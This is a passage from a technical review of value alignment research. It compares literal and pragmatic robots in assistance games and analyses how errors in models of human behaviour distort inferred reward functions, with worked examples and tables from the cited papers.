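In this game, the robot acts the same whether or not it recognises that the person is teaching. A literal robot infers from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, and a pragmatic robot infers that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, but both then make 50 of each. Both also respond to two staples by making 90 staples, so the whole benefit of teaching comes from the person's change of behaviour.

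*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a cooking game in which the robot's reading does matter. It borrows a model from cognitive science of how teachers pick examples and how learners interpret them. The human is noisily rational, but values an action partly for what the robot will do after seeing it. The pragmatic robot interprets each action on that assumption. In one example, a person wants soup while the robot believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never corrects its belief, and the meal fails.

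With four possible recipes and fairly reliable human actions (beta = 5), a pedagogic human paired with a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal human paired with a literal robot. When the human's actions were much noisier (beta = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so most of the advantage disappeared. In both pairs, the robot's assumption about the human was correct.

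### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan ask what happens when the assumption is false. U(H, R) is the payoff that a human policy H and a robot policy R earn together, which can be expected reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. H0 is the literal human and R0 is the literal robot. H1 is the pedagogic human and R1 is the pragmatic robot, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot.

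The proof rests on two definitions:

- A best response to a human policy H is a robot policy that earns at least as much with H as any other robot policy would. R0 is a best response to H0, and R1 is a best response to H1.
- An improving response to a robot policy is a human policy that earns at least as much with that robot as the human's previous policy did. H1 is an improving response to R0, so U(H1, R0) is at least U(H0, R0).

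The second definition asks much less than the first. The pedagogic human does not have to find the best way of teaching the literal robot. They can be irrational in any way that leaves the pair no worse off than if they had simply pursued the goal. From these definitions it follows that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. R1 is a best response to H1, so R0 cannot earn more with H1 than R1 does.
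2. H1 is an improving response to R0, so H1 earns at least as much with R0 as H0 does.
3. R0 is a best response to H0, so R1 cannot earn more with H0 than R0 does.

The proof doesn't depend on what the game is about, so the ranking holds in every game with a shared payoff. It also holds one level up, where the human teaches the pragmatic robot and the robot expects this, and for any other pair of neighbouring levels.

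Suppose the robot in the lawn example scores 1 minus the square of the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. Reporting its actual belief then maximizes its expected score. Milli and Dragan give no payoffs for their example, but the payoffs follow from their description of the two humans.

| Human | Robot | Score if forbidden | Score if allowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
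| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic robot's bad result comes entirely from literal people who could have walked on the grass and happened not to.

### Choosing a robot without choosing the human

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust, because a literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. On the lawn, the scores are 0.94 and 0.75. But this comparison changes both the person and the robot, and a designer chooses only the robot. The pragmatic robot ranks first with a pedagogic human, and the literal robot ranks first with a literal human. The theorem therefore does not show that a literal robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human.

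The literal robot is the right choice for a designer who has no idea which kind of human the robot will work with and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Both robots do worst with the literal human, and in that case the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one.

A designer with some idea of how many people teach can do better by looking at the sizes of the gaps. Call the pragmatic robot's advantage with a pedagogic human its gain, U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0), and its disadvantage with a literal human its loss, U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1). If a share q of people teach, the pragmatic robot is better on average when

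q > loss / (gain + loss).

On the lawn the gain is 0.056 and the loss is 0.083, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than 60 per cent of people teach. The theorem guarantees only that the gain and the loss are not negative, so in other games the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

Simulations give an idea of how large the gaps are in a game with several moves. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) ran all four pairs in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. Such games had been very hard to solve because a planner had to consider every way of assigning human actions to goals. Four actions (adding one of the three ingredients or waiting) and four recipes give 4⁴, or 256, assignments at each step. Because the human knows the goal, Malik and colleagues could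 compute the human's reply directly, which made one solver up to about 3,500 times faster.

When the simulated people were noisily rational and the robots allowed for that, the pairs cooked the right recipe at these rates:

| Human | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.969 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.752 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.484 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.409 |

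The order matches the ranking. Compared with the literal robot, the pragmatic robot gains 0.217 with a pedagogic human and loses only 0.075 with a literal human, so by the formula above it is the better choice once about 26 per cent of people teach. In this kitchen, a designer would need to be fairly sure that people do not teach before choosing the literal robot.

These simulations do not test the theorem exactly. The simulated pedagogic human plans for a pragmatic robot, so their teaching might not help a literal robot, although here it helped a great deal. With perfectly rational people, the order of the last two pairs was also reversed, as the literal human succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the pragmatic robot and 70 per cent with the literal one. Exact best responses cannot produce that reversal, so it is probably due to chance.

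The largest difference in the table is the 0.268 the human adds by teaching a literal robot. On similar grounds, Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might try to make robots easier to teach, rather than have them assume that people already teach.

Malik and colleagues also show that doing nothing can be a teaching signal. In a version with two recipes, the optimal human makes tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Waiting loses a turn, but any ingredient that belongs to both recipes might confuse the robot. A pragmatic robot then interprets a pause as a request for a sandwich, even if a literal person has only stopped to think.

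Practice also departs from the theorem because R0 and R1 are best responses to the humans in the robots' models, and real people match neither model exactly. This is how the literal robot could do slightly better in Milli and Dragan's data, even with people who were trying to teach.

### When a person cannot correct the literal robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fisac give the strongest reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do than a literal one, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of the human is accurate. They call a robot corrigible if a person can steer it to the right goal whatever it believed at the start. Their main example is a game in which the literal robot is not corrigible.

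A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, one on top of the other, each player has one block left to place, and the human goes first. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point and each wrong block costs 1 point, which gives these totals:

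| Human's block | Robot's block | Total for wide | Total for tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they choose the side half the time. If the literal robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of b, then after a side placement it gives it a probability of

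b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The same thing happens in other games. Suppose one goal has k best actions and a rival goal has m, and all k of the first goal's best actions are also best for the rival. A perfectly rational literal human picks each best action with probability 1/k under the first goal and 1/m under the rival. After seeing one of the shared actions, the literal robot gives the first goal a probability of

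m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b)).

This is less than 1 whenever b is less than 1. Lazarski and Fisac call it the inference ceiling, because the human cannot raise the robot's belief above it in one step by acting more rationally. If k equals m, the robot learns nothing.

In the block game, the ceiling is below one half when b is below 1/3. The robot then still assigns the tall shape a higher probability after a side placement, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by putting its block at the side. A person who wants the wide shape therefore has no action that will get it, even though the robot observes every move and updates its beliefs correctly by its own model.

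The pragmatic robot avoids this problem because it expects the person to consider how a literal robot would respond. But if that literal robot were perfectly rational and b were below 1/3, the person would get the tall shape whatever they did, so they would have no reason to prefer one action to the other. Lazarski and Fisac therefore add the assumption that the person imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, following the Boltzmann model with a finite beta.

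After a side placement, the imagined robot will occasionally put its own block at the side by mistake, which would complete the wide shape. A person who wants the wide shape should therefore choose the side. A person who wants the tall shape should start on top, because the imagined robot is then certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. Since each goal now has its own best action, a pragmatic robot that expects this reasoning takes a side placement to mean the wide shape and a top placement to mean the tall one, however unlikely it first thought the wide shape was.

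### What the escape requires

The person's preference between the two actions can be very small. It exists only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes, and it shrinks as that robot becomes more rational. The formulas in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* give its size. If b = 0.2 and the person wants the tall shape, starting on top is worth 0.44 points more than starting at the side when the imagined robot has a beta of 1, 0.07 points more when beta is 5, and 0.0025 points more when beta is 10.

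For the signal to be clear, the person has to act on this difference. To start on top 95 per cent of the time, they would need a beta of about 7 in the first case, 43 in the second and nearly 1,200 in the third. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when b is below 1/3, the rationality the person needs grows exponentially with the imagined robot's rationality. The person also needs to be more rational if the imagined robot is almost random, because its behaviour then hardly depends on what the person does. Their strongest results are for the limit of a perfectly rational person, who acts on even the smallest difference. If the pragmatic robot models the person as less rational, a side placement can fail to persuade it, just as it fails to persuade the literal robot.

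Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of action-separable games, in which a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In such a game, every goal has at least one teaching action that is best for that goal and no other, and taking it does not reduce the pair's reward. A single round of reasoning, from literal human to literal robot to pedagogic human to pragmatic robot, is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies. This takes no more computation than planning for a known goal, which removes one practical objection to pragmatic robots.

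Both conditions are hard to meet. Since two goals cannot share a teaching action, the person needs at least as many actions at that moment as there are possible goals. That rules out environments with as many goals as the one in *AssistanceZero*. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because infinitely many values of θ share three actions and the person with θ at 0.49 gives up 0.02 to signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work games in which one action suits several goals.

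A pragmatic robot also needs to share a convention with the person. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If the person expects the robot to fetch the red object when they press blue, they should press blue when they want red, and the robot should then fetch the red object. This reversed code works as well as the obvious one if both players use it. In the block game, the literal human's behaviour is a natural starting point for the convention. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute optimal pairs, they assume that the players can coordinate beforehand, which they acknowledge is infeasible in reality.

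People and robots might instead arrive at a convention by playing repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which the human's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only the human's action and the reward that follows. They give a learning algorithm for each player. In the long run, the two players together earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

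In this solution, the human rarely changes policy, so that the assistant has time to learn what each action means. This avoids assuming in advance that people are literal or pedagogic. But it requires people to follow an algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. A robot that has to infer someone's goals from behaviour usually has no such feedback.

### Both arguments in one game

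Lazarski and Fisac compare a literal robot with a pragmatic robot that is paired with the pedagogic human it expects. They do not test the pragmatic robot with a literal human, the combination Milli and Dragan warn about. This combination is realistic. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that language models read ambiguous instructions pragmatically by default and mostly continue to do so when the speaker means them literally, even though this causes errors.

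Lazarski and Fisac do not calculate the missing case, but it follows directly from their payoff matrices. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, the robots' initial belief reflects this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pedagogic human starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. The literal human also starts at the side for the wide shape, but chooses either placement with equal probability for the tall one. The literal robot always completes the tall shape, as described above. The pragmatic robot takes a side placement to mean "wide" and a top placement to mean "tall", and the right reply to either is to put its own block at the side.

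| Human | Robot | Payoff for wide | Payoff for tall | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The expected payoffs follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a tie in the middle, so the two papers do not contradict each other. The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.4 with a literal one. It is therefore better on average when more than half of people are pedagogic.

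That threshold depends on how rare the wide shape is. For b below 1/3, the share of people who must teach is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). It is 78 per cent when b is 0.1, 50 per cent when b is 0.2, and falls to zero as b approaches 1/3. Above 1/3, the two robots act identically because a single side placement is enough evidence for the literal robot too.

The threshold also depends on the robot's initial belief being right. Suppose the literal robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape when half of people want it. It still completes the tall shape every time, so its expected payoff falls to 1, whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot's expected payoff is 1.5 even if nobody teaches. More generally, if the literal robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below 1/3 but more than a third of people want it, the pragmatic robot does better with any mixture of literal and pedagogic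 people. Choosing the literal robot because it assumes less about human behaviour therefore means relying more on an assumption about what people want.

The order also changes if the designer compares the robots by their worst payoff over goals. The literal robot gets 0 when the person wants the wide shape, whatever that person does. The pragmatic robot gets 2 for the wide shape and at least 1 for the tall one, even with a literal human. That 1 is an average over the literal human's coin toss, and the pragmatic robot also gets 0 in a game where a literal human who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. So the safer reading depends on the criterion. The literal robot has the better guarantee (1.6 against 1.2) when the designer averages over goals and does not know whether people teach, but the pragmatic robot has the better one (1 against 0) when the designer considers the worst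 case over goals.

The pragmatic robot's guarantee holds in this game because the robot always puts its block at the side, so the person's own block determines which shape they get. The robot doesn't need to read the person correctly. A robot with no human model, programmed to always place its block at the side, would earn the same payoffs with both kinds of human.

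## How much error in the human model reward inference can tolerate

Every human model is wrong, so designers need to know how far an error can distort the inferred reward function. Some theorems suggest that a nearly right model is good enough, but others suggest that a tiny mistake about behaviour can reverse the inferred goal.

Hong and colleagues study a machine that picks the reward function under which its human model makes the observed actions most probable. Numbers called parameters, written θ, describe the reward function. The true parameters are θ*, the inferred ones are θ̃, and the squared distance between them is the inference error. The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

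KL = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the person really takes action a and q(a) is the model's forecast. It is zero when the two match. If someone picks the first of two options 90 per cent of the time and the model forecasts 80 per cent, it is about 0.037.

### A tiny modelling error with a large effect

The first theorem shows that, in tasks with continuous actions such as choosing a steering angle, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that for any human model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and under every reward function, but whose demonstrations mislead the machine. The squared error in the reward it infers is more than half of the largest possible.

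In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). Low numbers earn the most reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers when θ is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, a tiny interval around 0.99 attracts them a billion times more strongly than it should. The machine assumes the person is fully Boltzmann-rational, so when it sees them choose 0.99 once, it infers that θ is close to 1, when θ is actually close to 0.

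The quirk hardly registers in the divergence because the interval can be as narrow as we like. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, the person lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence is only about 0.012. (Hong and colleagues put the observed choice at exactly 1, where their formula gives a reward of zero for every θ, so these figures use 0.99.)

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, since the quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed data. They require every observed action to be the person's single most probable one, but when actions are continuous, the most probable action need not be typical. In this example, the data must consist entirely of a choice the person makes only once in 1,700 times. The construction also needs a continuum of actions. If there are only a few, and the model gives each a reasonable probability, a person cannot favour one of them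 a billion times more strongly than the model predicts without a large divergence.

### A bound on the average error

Their second main theorem is the hopeful one. Under a condition explained below,

expected squared distance between θ̃ and θ* ≤ (2 / c) × average KL.

The expectation on the left is over the demonstrations the machine might see. The average on the right is over situations, weighted by how often the person meets them, and it compares the person with the model only at the true reward parameters. The model's errors about situations the person never enters, or about goals they do not have, therefore do not add to this average.

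The constant c describes how sharply behaviour identifies one reward function. Hong and colleagues require "strong log-concavity", which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The larger c is, the faster the behaviour becomes improbable as θ moves away from its best value. If c is close to zero, many reward functions explain the behaviour almost equally well and the bound is too weak to be useful.

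The bound has a short proof when there is plenty of data. Let F(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions when the reward parameters are θ.

1. The machine chooses θ̃ because F peaks there. Since F bends downwards with curvature at least c, it must fall by at least c/2 times the squared distance on the way from θ̃ to θ*.
2. The squared distance is therefore at most (2/c) × (F(θ̃) − F(θ*)).
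3. No forecast gives the person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own probabilities do. So F(θ̃) − F(θ*) is at most the KL divergence between the person and the model at θ*.

The published proof is longer, and one of its steps treats an average over the person's real actions as a KL divergence at the inferred parameters, which is not true in general. The short proof avoids that step and gives a slightly stronger result, because step 2 ties the inference error to how much a wrong reward function improves the model's fit. An error in the human model, such as a wrong forecast of how often people hum, therefore does not harm the inference if no change in the rewards could compensate for it.

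Two corollaries bound the divergence itself for particular biases. In the first, the person has false beliefs about how the world responds to actions, for example by overestimating their own control over chance events. Let Δ be the largest total difference, for any action, between the outcome probabilities the person believes in and those in the model. In the second, the person is myopic and discounts by γ* while the model assumes γ̃. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R, the bounds are

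false beliefs: KL ≤ 2 × |A| × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

myopia: KL ≤ 2 × |A| × R × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they start out very large. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and a model that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.8, the second bound is 40. A model that predicts all four actions as equally likely, whatever the goal, never has a divergence above log 4, or about 1.39. To get a bound that low, the designer would have to guess the discount factor to within about 0.007.

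The log-concavity condition can also fail in ordinary settings. Roughly, it requires that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Any corridor that leads to two different prizes could produce this pattern. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could unknowingly infer a catastrophically wrong reward function.

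### A more accurate model that infers worse

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward function. Improving the human model lowers this bound, but the error can still increase while staying below it. The theorem therefore does not support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that, under these conditions, each improvement to the human model will make the inferred reward function more accurate.

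Suppose a machine is inferring how much more someone likes the train than the bus. The true difference is 1 unit and the person is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 1, so they take the train on 73 per cent of trips. They travel equally often on weekdays and at weekends. One human model wrongly includes a habit worth 1 unit that favours the bus on weekdays and the train at weekends. A second wrongly includes a habit worth half a unit that favours the bus every day.

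| Human model | Forecast of train trips at the true gap | Average KL | Inferred gap | Squared error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that switches at weekends | 50% on weekdays, 88% at weekends | 0.097 | 1.24 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Constant habit | 62% every day | 0.026 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The bounds assume that the gap has a known range of 0 to 2, which makes c about 0.045. Replacing the first model with the second would cut both the divergence and the bound by almost three quarters, but it would more than quadruple the squared error. The first model's two mistakes shift the estimate in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The second model makes one smaller mistake that always shifts the estimate in the same direction, and its full effect ends up in the inferred reward.

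The theorem guarantees that the error goes to zero as the divergence does, provided c stays fixed. A designer whose human model was very close to the truth would therefore be safe. But psychology can realistically only improve a model from poor to fair, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that each such improvement reduces the error. Inference did improve along with the model in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but that result covers only the biases they tested.

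### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which kinds of error in the human model do no damage. It treats a human model as a function f that turns every reward function into a policy, while the real person follows some other function, g. The machine observes the person's complete policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and infers a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if R is equivalent to R* whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f recover the goal when f is the correct model, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can produce.

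Two reward functions are equivalent in a weak sense if they make the same policies optimal, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters because real machines seldom find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones.

| Human model | Recovers the best policies if the person... | Recovers the whole ranking if the person... |
|---|---|---|
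| Perfect optimality | matches the model exactly | (never) |
| Boltzmann-rational | sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any beta |
| Maximal causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | fits the model with any weight on randomness |

The assumption of perfect optimality fails because it reduces a policy to a list of the best actions in each situation. If a real person departs from the model under some reward function, their list changes, and the machine has to infer a reward function with different best actions. For example, if someone takes the quick route home nine days in ten and the slow one on the tenth, the machine must infer that they like both equally. Even a perfectly optimal person's choices don't show how they rank the options they never choose.

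The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. If a person takes every action with nonzero probability, some reward function reproduces those probabilities, and under that reward function the most frequent action is the best one. The machine therefore finds the right optimal policies whenever people choose the best action more often than any other, regardless of the exact pattern of their mistakes.

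Error in the human model does matter for the ranking. Suppose three restaurants are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone who picks the best 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. With beta = 1, the machine infers that the first is ahead by log 18, or about 2.9, and that the other two are equally good. It is right about the favourite, but if the favourite closes, it is as likely to book a table at the worst restaurant as at the second best.

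A wrong beta is the only error that leaves the Boltzmann model's ranking intact. As in the earlier choices between A and B, it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor.

A person who fits the third model, maximal causal entropy, maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational person, who weighs each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on, this person allows for their own future randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several changes is slightly faster, because a missed connection would delay them by more than the time saved. Such a person may favour an action that is not strictly the best, and inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality would misinterpret them. (Hong and colleagues use the name "Boltzmann rational" for what Skalse and Abate call maximal causal entropy.)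 Skalse and Abate place this model's robustness between that of the other two.

The first row of the table matters most for the choice between crude and realistic models. Perfect optimality is the crudest of the three models, with no noise parameter to set, and it is the least robust. The Boltzmann model adds a parameter that the designer may set wrongly, but it still tolerates much more error. This is because each action is weaker evidence about a person's goals under this model, so a single detour does not prove that someone likes detours. This protection ends when people systematically fail to do what is best for them, like the student who keeps putting off a paper.

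Skalse and Abate also prove that whenever a wrong model is robust in this sense, the correct model would also recover the goal. So when a person's behaviour is completely known, a crude model can at best infer the goal as well as the correct one.

### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. The reason is a transformation called potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing what a person would do. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by

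new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Someone who discounts by γ ranks all policies exactly as before, because the discounted loss on leaving a state cancels the gain from entering it.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states, here called home, café and office. A person can walk from home to the office directly or go by way of the café, where a coffee is worth 1 to them. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the machine assumes 0.8. If Φ is 20 at the café and 0 elsewhere, potential shaping with the machine's discount factor adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 to the reward for walking to the café and subtracts 20 from the reward for walking from the café to the office.

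| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 1 | 17 |
| Café to office | 0 | −20 |
| Home straight to office | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the café route at 0.8 | 1 | 17 − 16 = 1 |
| Value of the café route at 0.9 | 1 | 17 − 18 = −1 |

The machine cannot distinguish the two reward functions because, with a discount factor of 0.8, both make the café route better by exactly 1. With the person's real discount factor, they lead to opposite choices.

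A more accurate guess at the discount factor does not remove the problem. If Φ(café) is x, the café route is worth 1 − 0.1x at the true discount factor, which is negative once x exceeds 10. If the machine had assumed 0.89, the route would be worth 1 − 0.01x, which is negative once x exceeds 100. However small the error, a large enough x makes the value negative. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar policies, though in 2023 they had supposed it would produce them.

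That proof uses a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping and overall scale. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, a machine with a standard human model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

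The same holds for a wrong model of how the world responds to actions. Suppose someone walks on a slippery board where a step to the right moves them straight right, diagonally up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of those moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves the same way under either. On a dry board where every step goes straight, stepping right is rewarded under the first function and penalised under the second.

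The theorems give severe results partly because they compare both reward functions under a single discount factor. A machine that uses a discount factor of 0.8 both to infer rewards and to plan among the same three places will still go by way of the café, because its two errors cancel. The errors cause problems when someone corrects the discount factor without inferring the rewards again, or uses the rewards in a new setting. This is still a serious limitation, because using rewards in new settings is the main reason to infer them instead of copying what people do.

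### Why one group is hopeful and the other alarmed

Hong and colleagues' corollary on myopia bounds the effect of a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that no error in it is safe. The walk to the office shows how both results can be correct. Suppose the machine knows that the direct walk is worth 0 and the walk from café to office is worth 5, and has to infer only the value of the coffee, which is really 1. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so they value the café route at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. If the machine assumes 0.8, it infers that the coffee is worth 1.5, because 1.5 + 4 = 5.5. That is wrong by 0.5, but if it had assumed 0.89, it would have been wrong by only 0.05. The error in the inferred value shrinks as the assumed discount factor gets closer to the true one, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound.

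If the machine instead infers all three rewards, it can raise x without making the behaviour any less probable, so the curvature c in that direction is zero and the bound of 2/c times the divergence becomes infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best. They call ambiguity "orthogonal" to their subject, but the example suggests that it is central, because ambiguity lets a small error in the human model cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

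The groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters, and they point out that performance can't be bounded without knowing something about where the machine will use the reward. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but doesn't change any decision, while a reward function close to zero is also close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

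Their preferred distance can also overstate how much an error matters. A person who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a very small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. Because the distance ignores scale, it counts this reversal as the worst possible mistake, although the person would lose almost nothing in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward has this weakness. Fixing the overall size of the reward function does not remove it, because most of that size can consist of potential shaping, which leaves the real preference as weak as before.

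They acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that a single strange reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee. A designer can rule out some strange reward functions. If only one of the three walks can carry any reward, the shaped reward function in the table is impossible, and a wrong discount factor no longer matters for the best policy. A prior that favours modest rewards would also make a gain of 17 followed by a loss of 20 improbable. But people do make such trades, for instance when they borrow 17 and repay 20, so a prior that excludes them will sometimes exclude the true reward function.

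Other researchers have read the negative results as a reason to stop assuming a model of the human. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups to support learning the link from behaviour to reward directly from examples. It says Skalse and Abate show that a wrong model almost always yields a wrong reward function. This summary is too strong for the Boltzmann model, because inference with that model gives the right optimal policies for a large class of people whose behaviour it does not describe.

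*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to resolve the ambiguity, from van der Laan and colleagues. Behaviour identifies the reward function exactly if the designer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In the example, the designer would only need to know that walking to the office brings no reward from either starting point, which would leave only the reward for coffee to infer.

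Watching people in more than one environment can also rule out the shaped reward function, with less prior knowledge. Suppose that on some days the café is so busy that half of all visits end there, with no onward walk. For a machine that assumes 0.8, the café route is still worth 1 under the true reward function, but 17 − 8 = 9 under the shaped one. The person would take the route 73 per cent of the time under the true function and practically always under the shaped one, so the machine can reject the shaped one by observing how often the person takes it.

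Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The machine first cycles through the available environments and then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the reward. After the first phase, the worst loss across those environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people follow the maximal causal entropy model with a known level of noise. If people do not behave this way, the guarantee still holds, but with an added error proportional to how far they fall short of that model's optimum. A person who is slightly noisier than expected therefore adds little error, but further demonstrations do not reduce it.

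## Experiments with simulated people

Theorems bound how far a wrong human model can distort the inferred reward function, but they don't give the size of the distortion for ordinary biases in ordinary tasks. Researchers have mostly measured it on simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter who asked volunteers about their goals would need a human model to interpret the answers. An experimenter also can't instruct a volunteer to be myopic but otherwise rational. A simulated person has exactly the goal and bias that the programmer chose, so researchers can apply several human models to the same behaviour and see which one infers the goal most accurately.

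### Assuming noisy rationality for a biased person

Chan and colleagues create biased people by altering the Bellman equation, which gives the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)).

A rational person chooses the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted later value. Each bias changes one part of this calculation. Someone with an illusion of control raises every probability to a power n and rescales them to sum to 1, so with n = 2 an 80 per cent chance of success seems like 94 per cent. An optimist gives outcomes extra weight in proportion to exp(ω × value), where ω measures the optimism. Someone who remembers only the best moment of an experience replaces the sum of present and future reward with roughly the larger of the two.

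The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The machine watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A perfect inference scores 0, and treating all 64 candidates as equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16.

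The machine's log loss rose when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with beta = 10 but the person had a different bias. The increase was far larger than the differences in loss between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the machine would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. The same assumption also did great harm in a simulated driving task. These results are the strongest experimental evidence against crude human models.

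An invented example shows how observing a person can make inference about their goals worse than not observing them. A person can walk to a nearby prize worth 1 or a distant prize that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The person is so myopic that they always take the nearby prize, so their choice reveals nothing about the distant one. A machine that keeps its prior has a log loss of 0.69. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with beta = 10 has an average log loss of 5.0, because it assigns almost no probability to the distant prize being worth 2, which is true half the time. With beta = 1 the loss is 0.81, and with beta = 0.1 it is 0.694, almost the same as the prior's.

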